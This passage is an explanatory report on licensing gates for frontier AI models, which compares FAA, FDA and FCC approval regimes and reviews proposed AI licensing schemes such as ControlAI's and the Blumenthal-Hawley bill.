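# Licensing frontier AI models: how market-access gates work, what security agencies change, and whether industry coalitions can narrow them

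## What is a licensing gate?

A licensing gate is a rule that nobody may sell, release or export a product until a public authority, or an examiner it recognises, has approved it. Governments use such gates for medicines, aircraft, medical devices and radio equipment. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed one for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) counts the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the idea's public supporters. The effect of such a gate would depend heavily on its details, above all on which models it covers and whether the authority or examiner can in practice refuse approval.

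Political scientists call this arrangement "approval regulation". *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models a version in which a government regulator must approve a product before it enters the market, and decides based on experiments it can observe. American administrative lawyers use the term "permit". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defines a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, open to review in court, to do something that a statute otherwise prohibits.

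The word "licence" is too broad to define a gate by itself. In the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, it includes registrations, memberships and even statutory exemptions. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses "licensing" for a system in which developers register with a government body that then requires them to follow certain practices. Such a system may or may not include a gate.

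### How a gate differs from other rules

One quick way to identify a licensing gate is to check whether a company must legally wait for the authority's answer before going ahead.

Registration involves no real wait. Under the *Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, import licensing is "automatic" if the authority grants every application, within ten working days at most. All other import licensing is non-automatic, and only then can the authority refuse an importer who meets the formalities. Many systems fall in between. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes notice-of-intent systems, in which a firm tells the agency what it plans and goes ahead unless the agency acts to stop it. The paper treats these as a form of general permit, which an agency issues in advance for a whole category of activity and whose default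 is "permitted until prohibited". A licensing gate has the default of a specific permit, "prohibited until permitted", which an agency grants to one applicant after studying that applicant's case.

Proposals for AI regulation can move from notification to a gate with little change in wording. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval for particular runs. Notification alone is not a gate, but the safety case becomes part of one once a regulator who finds it unconvincing can stop the run. The paper holds that runs should not go ahead if regulators cannot get assurance that they are acceptably safe, so a gate may exist at the safety-case stage, before anyone calls it preapproval.

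A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information such as test results or a safety plan. Even if the results are alarming, the developer can release the model as long as it publishes them. Purchasing rules restrict only what the government itself buys. A ministry may refuse to buy untested models, but the developer can still sell them to everyone else.

Liability applies through the courts after harm has occurred. Salvador recounts the standard example of its limits. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors retrieved what remained. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC*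 (2006), on services, applies the same reasoning. Member states may subject a service to an authorisation scheme only if, among other conditions, a later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective".

For frontier models, the result of that test depends on how the developer releases the model. Once a developer has posted a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on the internet, or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall them. The case is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, though a thief could still copy its weights.

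Voluntary testing is the hardest category to separate from licensing. A developer chooses to hand its model to a government laboratory and may release it whatever the laboratory finds. But developers may have little choice if they all expect trouble for skipping the test. The European Union's services directive recognises this kind of pressure. Its definition of an authorisation scheme covers any procedure in which a provider is "in effect required" to seek a formal or implied decision. If no law requires approval but developers in practice wait for the government's agreement before release, this is de facto licensing.

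### The parts of a gate

The same eight parts recur in licensing gates, whatever the product. One is the trigger, the test that brings a product within the gate's scope, meaning the products, firms and activities it covers. Salvador's trigger is the amount of computation a developer plans to use for training, which a regulator can learn before the model exists. He says one of the main obstacles to his scheme is that a computation threshold may fail to filter out safe models.

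A trigger also determines when review happens. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, find that licensing deployment is closer to the practice in other high-risk industries. But they think it may not be enough alone, because thieves can steal a model before deployment, and developers use models internally and test them on small groups first. Smith would set requirements for the computing cluster and the training run as well as for deployment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider gates before training, before releasing weights and before opening an API, the interface through which outside software calls a model.

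The next element is the evidence that the applicant must supply. In Salvador's scheme, which he bases mainly on aircraft certification, the regulator writes a list of requirements during training, and the developer plans a set of experiments for each one. After training, the developer must use the experiments to show that the requirements have been met. There is no natural threshold for how much evidence is enough. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models approval as a decision about when to stop learning.

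The examiners may be the authority's own staff, private third-party assessors that the state recognises for testing or auditing, or the maker's own employees, who can do part of the regulator's work under delegated certification. Smith points out that machine-learning experts work mostly in industry and academia and are scarce in the federal government, which gives any AI regulator a reason to use outside examiners.

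A time limit can decide the outcome of an application, depending on what happens if the authority misses it. Under the services directive, the authority must fix and publish a reasonable period, which starts when the file is complete and can be extended once. If the authority doesn't respond in time, the applicant has its authorisation, unless an overriding public interest justifies another arrangement. US law sets a looser standard, under which agencies are to decide "within a reasonable time". According to Salvador, the 1938 drug law gave the regulator only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and the 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster, raised that to 180. For AI, by contrast, Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of the technology.

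A licensing gate also includes the power to refuse approval or attach conditions to it. Carpenter's *Approval Regulation* (2009) allows for a partial veto as well as a full one. The European services directive limits this power by requiring authorities to use clear, objective criteria, publish them in advance and grant authorisation to any applicant who meets them. Under Salvador's proposal, the regulator would issue a deployment card with each approval, setting the conditions under which the developer may lawfully offer the model.

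The right to appeal protects applicants against bad refusals. The directive requires authorities to give full reasons for a refusal and to let it be challenged in court. WTO members must give a refused importer a right of appeal or review and, on request, the reasons for the refusal.

The last two parts of a gate are rules for what happens after approval. One covers later changes to the product, since approval of one version proves little about a heavily altered one. The other covers withdrawal. In the United States, the *Administrative Procedure Act* normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw a licence. The Act makes exceptions for wilful conduct and for public health, interest or safety.

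### What counts as narrowing

Narrowing a gate means changing it to cover fewer products, require less evidence, take less time, or give the authority less power to refuse. An observer can look for narrowing by comparing the old and new text for each part of the gate. The law in the table is imaginary.

| Part | The law at first | The law after narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations | Covers models whose training took more than 10^27 |
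| Evidence | The developer gives the examiner full test results and the model itself | The developer sends a summary of its own tests |
| Examiner | Agency staff test the model | The agency must accept a report from a firm that the developer picks |
| Time limit | 180 days, and silence means no | 30 days, and silence means yes |
| Refusal and conditions | The agency may refuse or limit release to vetted customers | The agency may only ask for a warning label |
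| Appeal | A refusal stands until a court overturns it | The developer may release the model while the court decides |
| Later changes | Each major retraining needs a new approval | One approval covers all later versions |
| Withdrawal | The agency may suspend a licence at once | The agency must first give 90 days' notice |

A carve-out is a written exception that takes a class of products or firms out of a gate's scope. It narrows the gate more firmly than a light procedure does because, as Biber and Ruhl explain, an agency can add demands to a general permit over time but cannot bring an exempt activity back into the programme. They also observe that some features of a permit, such as the factual burden on the applicant, vary by degree, while others, such as judicial review, are either available or not.

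A fair measure of how much a rule has changed applies both versions to the same list of products. A trigger of 10^26 operations covers more models every year as developers spend more on training, so a legislature that raises the figure may only be holding the number of covered models steady. Similarly, if a sponsor's first draft asks for more than he expects to get, the difference between that draft and the final law overstates what opponents won.

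Delay, repeal and weak enforcement can also look like narrowing to a company that wants to sell. Delay moves the gate's starting date without changing what the gate requires, though a long enough delay can help a company as much as an exemption would. Repeal removes the gate. Under weak enforcement, the text stays the same but the authority stops inspecting or approves everything, which shows up in refusal rates and staffing.

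A change that suits large firms also doesn't prove that those firms obtained it. Carpenter (2004) models a regulator that is still learning about products and faces varying political pressure, and asks whether bigger firms might receive what looks like protection even when no industry has captured the agency. To show that a coalition caused a gate to narrow, we need evidence beyond the narrowing itself.

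### When narrowing helps and when it empties the gate

Let p be the share of dangerous products among those that the authority reviews, s the share of those that the test catches, and H the harm that each would do. Let f be the share of safe products that the authority wrongly refuses, B the benefit lost with each of these, and D the cost of one review, including the cost of waiting. The expected gain per product reviewed is then

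p·s·H − (1 − p)·f·B − D

The numbers in this example are all invented. A gate reviews 200 models a year, four of which are dangerous, so p is 0.02. The test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models, each of which would do $1,000 million of harm. The authority wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe models, each worth $100 million, and each review costs $5 million. The average gain per model reviewed is $14 million in prevented harm, minus $4.9 million in value lost to wrong refusals and $5 million for the review, which leaves $4.1 million.

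If the legislature cuts the scope to 40 models, all four dangerous models could stay in scope, or a carve-out could remove three of them.

| | Wide scope | Narrow, well aimed | Narrow, badly aimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models reviewed | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Dangerous models among them | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| p | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Gain per model ($ million) | 4.1 | 60.5 | 7.6 |
| Total gain ($ million) | 820 | 2,420 | 305 |

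The well-aimed cut almost triples the total gain, because the developers of 160 safe models no longer pay for review or risk a wrong refusal. The badly aimed cut raises the gain per model, so its sponsors could truthfully call the gate more efficient, but the total gain falls by more than half. If the carve-out also exempted the fourth dangerous model, the gate would catch no dangerous models and lose $400 million a year.

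A carve-out raises the total gain when q, the share of dangerous products among those it exempts, is below (f·B + D) / (s·H + f·B), which here is 10/705, or about 1.4 per cent. The well-aimed carve-out exempts 160 models, none of them dangerous, so it raises the total gain. The badly aimed one also exempts 160, but three of them (1.9 per cent) are dangerous, so it lowers the gain. If H were ten times larger, the threshold would fall to about 0.14 per cent. People who disagree about how much harm a frontier model could do will therefore disagree about the gate's proper scope, even if they agree on everything else.

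Requiring less evidence can do as much damage as reducing the scope. If the gate still covers all 200 models, but a cheaper test lowers D to $2 million and s from 70 to 30 per cent, the gain per model becomes 6 − 4.9 − 2, a loss of $0.9 million.

Nobody has firm values to put into the formula for real frontier models. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy, which leaves s uncertain, and the wider argument about AI risk is about p and H. The formula also omits some effects of licensing. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff ask whether approval changes what consumers believe about the products on offer, which could be a benefit. Biber and Ruhl note that the fixed costs of permits weigh most on small firms, and D does not count firms that never apply. ACUS advises agencies to lean towards case-by-case permits when an activity's effects are large and vary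 a good deal between instances. That fits the arithmetic fairly well, because someone has to test the products when a simple trigger cannot sort the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

Three questions remain for frontier AI. How do governments design gates that catch dangerous products without imposing too great a burden? Do results change when a security agency (an intelligence, defence, police or national cybersecurity body) helps examine them? Can industry coalitions, meaning companies or trade associations that act jointly on a rule, narrow a gate?

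## How do regulators license aircraft, medical devices and radios?

The United States has licensed aircraft, medical devices and radio equipment for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) supervises the private bodies that approve radios. Congress or the agencies themselves have narrowed all three licensing gates over time.

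| | Aircraft design (FAA type certificate) | High-risk device (FDA premarket approval) | Device similar to one on sale (FDA 510(k) clearance) | Radio transmitter (FCC certification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new type of aircraft, engine or propeller | High risk to patients | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The device transmits on purpose |
| Evidence | Analyses, inspections and flight tests for each applicable rule | Direct proof of safety and effectiveness | Comparison with the similar device | Test report from an accredited laboratory |
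| Examiner | FAA staff, and company staff acting for the FAA | FDA staff | FDA staff or, for some devices, a private reviewer | Private certification body |
| Clock | A schedule agreed with the applicant | 180 days in the statute | Usually 90 days | Depends on the certifier; months for some new technologies |
| Changed product | Amended or supplemental certificate for a major change | Supplement to the approval | New 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New filing for some changes to hardware or software |

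### Aircraft

A new airliner needs several approvals before it flies passengers. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to keep building that design, and an airworthiness certificate covers one particular aircraft.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes how a company gets the first two. The company briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet. If the existing rules don't fit the design, the agency can write special conditions, grant exemptions or accept another measure that gives equivalent safety. Next, the company writes a certification plan for each regulation, saying which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance. The FAA evaluates these plans before the main testing begins, a step that Salvador's AI proposal copies.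 The company and the agency therefore know in advance what would count as a pass.

During testing, FAA staff check that the prototypes match the drawings, assess whether individual parts and the whole aircraft comply, and oversee flight tests. The company must fix any problems and then certify that the design meets the agreed certification basis. The FAA verifies this and issues the type certificate.

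The FAA has no deadline for deciding on an application, but under federal regulations an application for a large airliner expires after five years. A company that takes longer has to reapply or accept a later version of the rules.

Before issuing a production certificate, the FAA audits the company's organisation, facilities and quality system. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". A company without a production certificate can build under the type certificate alone for up to six months, but it must make every aircraft available for FAA inspection. Auditing the factory therefore saves the FAA from inspecting each aircraft, provided that the factory keeps working as it did during the audit.

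Only FAA inspectors and people the agency has authorised may issue an airworthiness certificate, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*. The certificate stays valid as long as the aircraft matches its approved design and the owner maintains it properly.

Under the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*, a company that makes a major change to an approved design needs a supplemental or amended type certificate rather than a new one. Parts of the aircraft unaffected by the change can often stay under older requirements. Boeing used an amended certificate for the 737 MAX, a later version of a jet that the FAA first certified in 1967.

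### Delegation and the 737 MAX

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to private people and organisations. In 2005 the FAA issued a rule creating Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company can run a unit of its own employees who issue approvals on the agency's behalf. The rule expanded the tasks that organisations could perform and made more organisations eligible. It also shifted the FAA's focus from dealing with individual engineers towards supervising a company's system for making approvals.

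The main argument for delegation is that staff are scarce. *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the American law firm Adams and Reese, argues that delegation lets the FAA concentrate on safety-critical or novel issues while industry specialists handle more routine work. In 2004, before ODA existed, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that designees carried out more than 90 per cent of the FAA's certification activities, though that figure includes work such as testing pilots.

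Congress pushed delegation further in the *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018*, which required the FAA to delegate fully the functions in a company's approved procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety. The agency also had to set up an office to oversee ODA and keep it consistent. The president signed the Act on 5 October 2018. On 29 October a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

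In both 737 MAX crashes, a flight-control program named MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had designed the program to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail, and FAA staff did not fully understand the final version when the agency certified the aircraft.

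The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. A harsher report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's employees faced conflicts of interest.

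In January 2020, by contrast, a committee appointed by the Department of Transportation supported delegation as an effective tool. It did not think that treating the MAX as an entirely new type would necessarily have produced a safer aircraft. American airline travel had become much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on designees, which counts in delegation's favour. But engines, training and air traffic control, among other things, also improved in those decades, so the trend can't show how delegation affected safety. The MAX inquiries explain one failure in great detail, but they don't compare the failure rate of delegated work with that of work by FAA staff.

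The inquiries do show a weakness in the argument that delegation frees the FAA to concentrate on novel issues. The agency can do so only if it knows which features are novel, and for MCAS it depended on Boeing for that information.

Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of December 2020. The Act gave the FAA a direct role in approving the individual company employees who act on its behalf, made it unlawful for company supervisors to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. For airliners, the FAA must now check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings about critical systems. The Act also ordered an expert review of Boeing. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* records that the panel included people from NASA, labour unions, airlines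 and other manufacturers with delegated authority, and that it published its report on 26 February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against employees doing the FAA's work.

By then the MAX had also had a manufacturing failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The design was sound in this respect, but the factory had not followed it. Production and airworthiness certificates are the part of the gate that is supposed to cover such failures.

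In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again. In October 2025 a new FAA order extended ODA to the certification of pilots. The FAA's *General ACODA Briefing* attributes the change to a growing workload and the needs of the public. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from a trade association for aviation businesses, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction. It adds that the order will eventually replace some individual designees with organisations, which the FAA finds more efficient to manage. The 2020 Act tightened delegation in the areas where the MAX had gone wrong, but the FAA kept expanding it elsewhere.

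### Medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as ordinary bandages, need no review before sale, though their makers must still follow general rules, such as those on labelling. Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance. Class III devices, which include many implants and life-sustaining machines, generally need premarket approval.

These routes differ mainly in what the company has to prove. For premarket approval, it must show directly that its device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. For 510(k) clearance, it must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker can use another route, De Novo, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others.

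The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* sets out the test for substantial equivalence. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is also the same, it passes. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must show with data that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The data might come from bench tests, software validation or, in some cases, clinical studies.

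A predicate may have entered the market through a 510(k) too. A device cleared today can therefore rest on a chain of comparisons going back to a device sold before 28 May 1976, when Congress brought in the present system. Each comparison can look reasonable even if the newest device differs considerably from the oldest.

A 510(k) works as a full gate, even though the statute calls it a "notification", because the company can't sell the device until the FDA sends a letter clearing it. A company that fails the test can try again with new data, ask for the De Novo route, petition to have the device type reclassified, or apply for premarket approval. Makers of some devices can send their application to a private reviewer that the FDA recognises. The 510(k) is lighter than the FAA's gate in that the FDA doesn't usually inspect the factory before clearance, although it can do so at any time afterwards.

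In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and an average of 20 hours on a 510(k). The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* reports that the average 510(k) has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages, though longer submissions don't necessarily get closer review.

Under a 2002 law, companies pay the FDA fees to review their medical devices. In the fiscal year to September 2026 the standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k) and $579,272 for a premarket approval, with discounts for small businesses. In return, the FDA agrees with industry on performance goals, including a decision on 95 per cent of 510(k)s within 90 days. The 90 days exclude time spent waiting for a company to answer the agency's questions, so reviews often take longer. Supporters say the fees pay for reviewers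 whom Congress would not otherwise fund. Critics worry that an agency which negotiates its budget and deadlines with applicants will start to treat them as customers. Companies pay whether or not the FDA clears their devices, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval, though the performance goals give the agency an incentive to decide quickly.

### Do 510(k) devices fail more often?

The FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, an older guidance document, warns that reading the 510(k) test too broadly would let devices with new uses or new risks reach the market without adequate control. Reading it too narrowly would require premarket approval unnecessarily and favour companies already selling similar devices in 1976.

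The best-known evidence that the test is too loose is *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011). It examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA judged that the device could cause serious health problems or death. The agency had cleared 80 of the devices (71 per cent) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19 per cent) through premarket approval. Another eight were exempt from review.

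These numbers show that many devices capable of killing people had gone through the lighter route. They don't show that 510(k) devices are more likely to fail, because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it cleared 3,000 devices and approved 50, and that 30 of the cleared devices and five of the approved ones were later recalled. Cleared devices would account for 86 per cent of the recalls, but only 1 per cent of them would have been recalled, compared with 10 per cent of approved devices. Dubin and colleagues (2021), who followed devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017, found a higher risk of recall among those with premarket approval. That doesn't cleanly compare the two routes either, because the riskiest products need premarket approval.

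*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva, Caraballo and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of this problem by comparing 510(k) devices with one another. Devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. This could partly reflect the kind of product, since some device types are dangerous whoever makes them. But it suggests that the chain of comparisons can pass on defects, as critics had feared.

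The FDA defends the 510(k) programme by arguing that fewer than 2 per cent of 510(k) devices face a serious or moderate recall in any year, and that this has held for more than a decade while devices became more complex. The agency has also stopped companies from using 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, 1,477 of them since 2012. It also argues that needless premarket approvals would delay patients' access and take reviewers away from high-risk products. These arguments are plausible, but they come from the agency that runs the programme, and a recall rate excludes defects that nobody has noticed.

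In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) process. It argued that comparing a new device with an older one cannot establish that the new device is safe and effective if nobody ever established this for the older one. The FDA kept the process and tightened parts of it.

### Software that left the gate, and software that changes

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed the FDA's gate more directly, by excluding certain software functions from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion covers software for administration, general wellness and electronic patient records, and software that stores, transfers or displays medical data. It also covers some software that helps doctors make decisions.

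That last exclusion applies only if the software meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, so a program that looks for tumours in X-rays could not qualify. It must offer its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one independently and so not rely primarily on the software. A program that matches a patient's records against published treatment guidelines and shows the doctor the relevant passage could qualify.

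The case for the carve-out is strong for billing software, which is unlikely to injure anyone. For decision-support software, the case depends on whether doctors check the reasons it gives. If they do, they act as the examiner and an FDA review adds less. If they are busy and the software is usually right, they may stop checking. Unreviewed software can perform badly. Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at a Michigan hospital. The program, which hospitals had adopted without an FDA review, missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

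That program probably never met the Cures Act's conditions, so it would be unfair to blame the Act for it. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software that raises a sepsis alarm remains a device. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on some programs that give the doctor a single recommendation. The Act lets the agency bring an excluded function back under review if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But makers of excluded software don't have to send the FDA the injury and malfunction reports that device makers must file, so the agency is less likely to learn of such harm. For the same reason, nobody has good figures on the harm or benefit that the exclusion has produced.

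Software that still needs FDA clearance poses another problem, because its makers want to keep updating it. Under the ordinary rules, a company needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company decides whether a change meets that test, and the FDA recommends that it record its reasons. A developer that retrains an AI model every few months would either apply repeatedly or leave the model unchanged after clearance.

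In December 2022 Congress gave companies another option, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews them together. Under the agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how updates reach users.

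For example, a company might sell a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, with a plan that allows the company to retrain it on images from new models of scanner. The protocol could require the company to test each new version on a fixed set of scans that the developers never use for training. The new version would have to catch at least as many strokes as the old one without raising more false alarms. The company could release an update that passes without asking the FDA again, but the plan wouldn't cover one that fails. Nor would it cover a change that had the program diagnose tumours, because the device has to keep its intended use.

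Congress also kept these plans from speeding up the chain of 510(k) comparisons. Another company that uses the program as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with later versions that the agency never examined.

The plans narrow the gate by removing some reviews. The FDA no longer sees the results of each update before it reaches patients, and has to trust the company to run the protocol honestly. In exchange, the FDA sets the tests in advance, which is better than the ordinary position where the company alone judges whether a change is significant. The plans work best when the company can say beforehand how its product will change.

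### Radio equipment

The FCC's gate exists mainly to stop devices from interfering with radio services. The agency requires certification for most devices that transmit deliberately, including mobile phones and wireless networking equipment. Products that only give off radio energy as a side effect, such as LED bulbs, microwave ovens and computer peripherals, can use a supplier's declaration of conformity instead. A laptop needs certification for its Wi-Fi transmitter and a declaration for the rest of its electronics.

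Under a supplier's declaration, the company tests the product, declares that it complies and keeps the records. This isn't a licensing gate in the sense used here, because the company doesn't wait for anyone's approval. A party in the United States must take responsibility for compliance and give the FCC a test report if the agency asks. Products sold this way don't appear in any FCC database, so there is no official count of them.

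Certification involves a wait. The manufacturer has an accredited laboratory test the device, then sends the results to a telecommunication certification body, a private company that the FCC recognises. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, this body reviews the file, decides whether the device complies and issues the grant through the FCC's electronic system. The FCC's *Application for Equipment Authorization* (2025) estimates that testing costs $2,000 on average and the certification body's review costs $1,000, although testing a complex device can cost $50,000.

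After FCC approval, a manufacturer can make some modifications to a device without filing anything. It has to file if a change makes the device perform worse than the original application reported, even if the device still meets the rules. A software update also requires a filing if it takes a software-defined radio outside its approved frequencies, power or type of signal.

The FCC's equipment authorisation system seems to have handled between 30,000 and 45,000 products a year recently. The FCC's *Equipment Authorization System Updates* (2023) reports just over 32,000 applications in 2021 and a monthly rate for 2022 equivalent to nearly 40,000 a year. The FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2024) gives 33,925 authorisations for 2023. IB-Lenhardt's *FCC Certification Market 2025* (2026) reports 43,131 certifications for 2025, but its monthly figures add up to 42,131, and the company owns the certifier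 it ranks first. The FCC's paperwork estimate of August 2025 assumes only 16,535 applications a year, which is hard to reconcile with any of these figures.

The FCC used to do more of this work itself. According to Compliance Testing, a private certifier, that changed in 2015, when the agency began requiring companies to send most applications to a certification body. ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs, had urged the FCC not to hand over its authority so quickly. It sided with the National Association of Broadcasters, which was concerned about how well the private certifiers were already performing. Compliance Testing, which earns its income from certification, says the change simplified the process for manufacturers and the FCC.

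The FCC kept a say over the hardest cases by publishing a list of technologies whose test methods are not yet mature. A certifier must get guidance from FCC staff before approving anything on the list. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) reports that staff processed 1,202 such items in 2025 and that the wait can be several months. Like the FAA, the FCC delegates routine work to private examiners and involves its own staff when the work is novel. But the FCC decides in advance which categories count as novel, so it relies less on applicants to point out what is unusual about their products.

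The certifiers must also test samples of the devices they have approved, at least 5 per cent for ordinary radio performance, which would be about 1,700 devices for 2023. This check is useful, but the certifiers run it on their own approvals and are paid by the companies whose products they test. In its 2026 order the FCC told its staff to revise the sampling procedures and publish significant failures. It also cited a testing company's figure that American laboratories had tested only 3.6 per cent of the devices certified in 2024, which means the evidence behind most approvals comes from abroad.

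The FCC has also relaxed the lighter procedure. Until 2017, some products that didn't need certification still had to be tested by an accredited laboratory and carry an FCC logo. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) replaced these requirements with the present supplier's declaration, on the grounds that better testing technology, equipment and standards had made accredited laboratories unnecessary for these products. That may well be right, since a faulty LED bulb that disturbs a neighbour's radio does little damage and the FCC can demand the test report afterwards. But there is no register of declared products, so it would be hard to tell whether interference grew after the change. The FCC has made an exception for equipment on its Covered List of national-security risks, which neither procedure can authorise.

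Radio certification still depends on the government, even though private bodies examine the devices. During the federal shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, these bodies remained in business, but the FCC system they use to issue grants was not operating normally. IB-Lenhardt counted 3,897 certifications in September and 31 in October.

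## What licensing has been proposed for frontier AI?

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke its safety standards. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, discussed licensing as one way to enforce such standards. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. In August 2024, Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposed a procedure borrowed from aircraft certification. Congress did not enact any of these proposals.

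Newer proposals use the same terms, such as testing, licensing and independent evaluation, but they would give the government very different powers. Some would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Others would license auditors and let developers decide whether to release their models, and still others would let the government stop a model only in an emergency.

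### Permission to train or release

The strictest proposed licensing scheme is in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI. It would turn national AI safety institutes, which several governments set up to study advanced AI, into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence before using more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including a way to shut the system down. Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product added no significant capabilities.

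The compute licence would apply even to small data centres. One that only just met the threshold would take about three years (10^8 seconds) to perform 10^25 operations. Licensing such sites might stop developers from spreading a training run across several of them, but it would also cover a lot of computing unrelated to frontier models.

ControlAI would also ban some capabilities outright, even in models below the thresholds. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, or let AI systems improve or develop other AI systems. The second ban would conflict with current practice. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. A developer that broke a ban could lose its licences and its systems, and could face prosecution. ControlAI sets no deadline for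 the regulator's decisions.

Blumenthal and Hawley returned in September 2025 with a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The department would attack the models with methods at least as strong as those it expected from real attackers, and bring in outside assessors where feasible. Nobody could deploy a covered model, or release it as open source, without complying with the programme.

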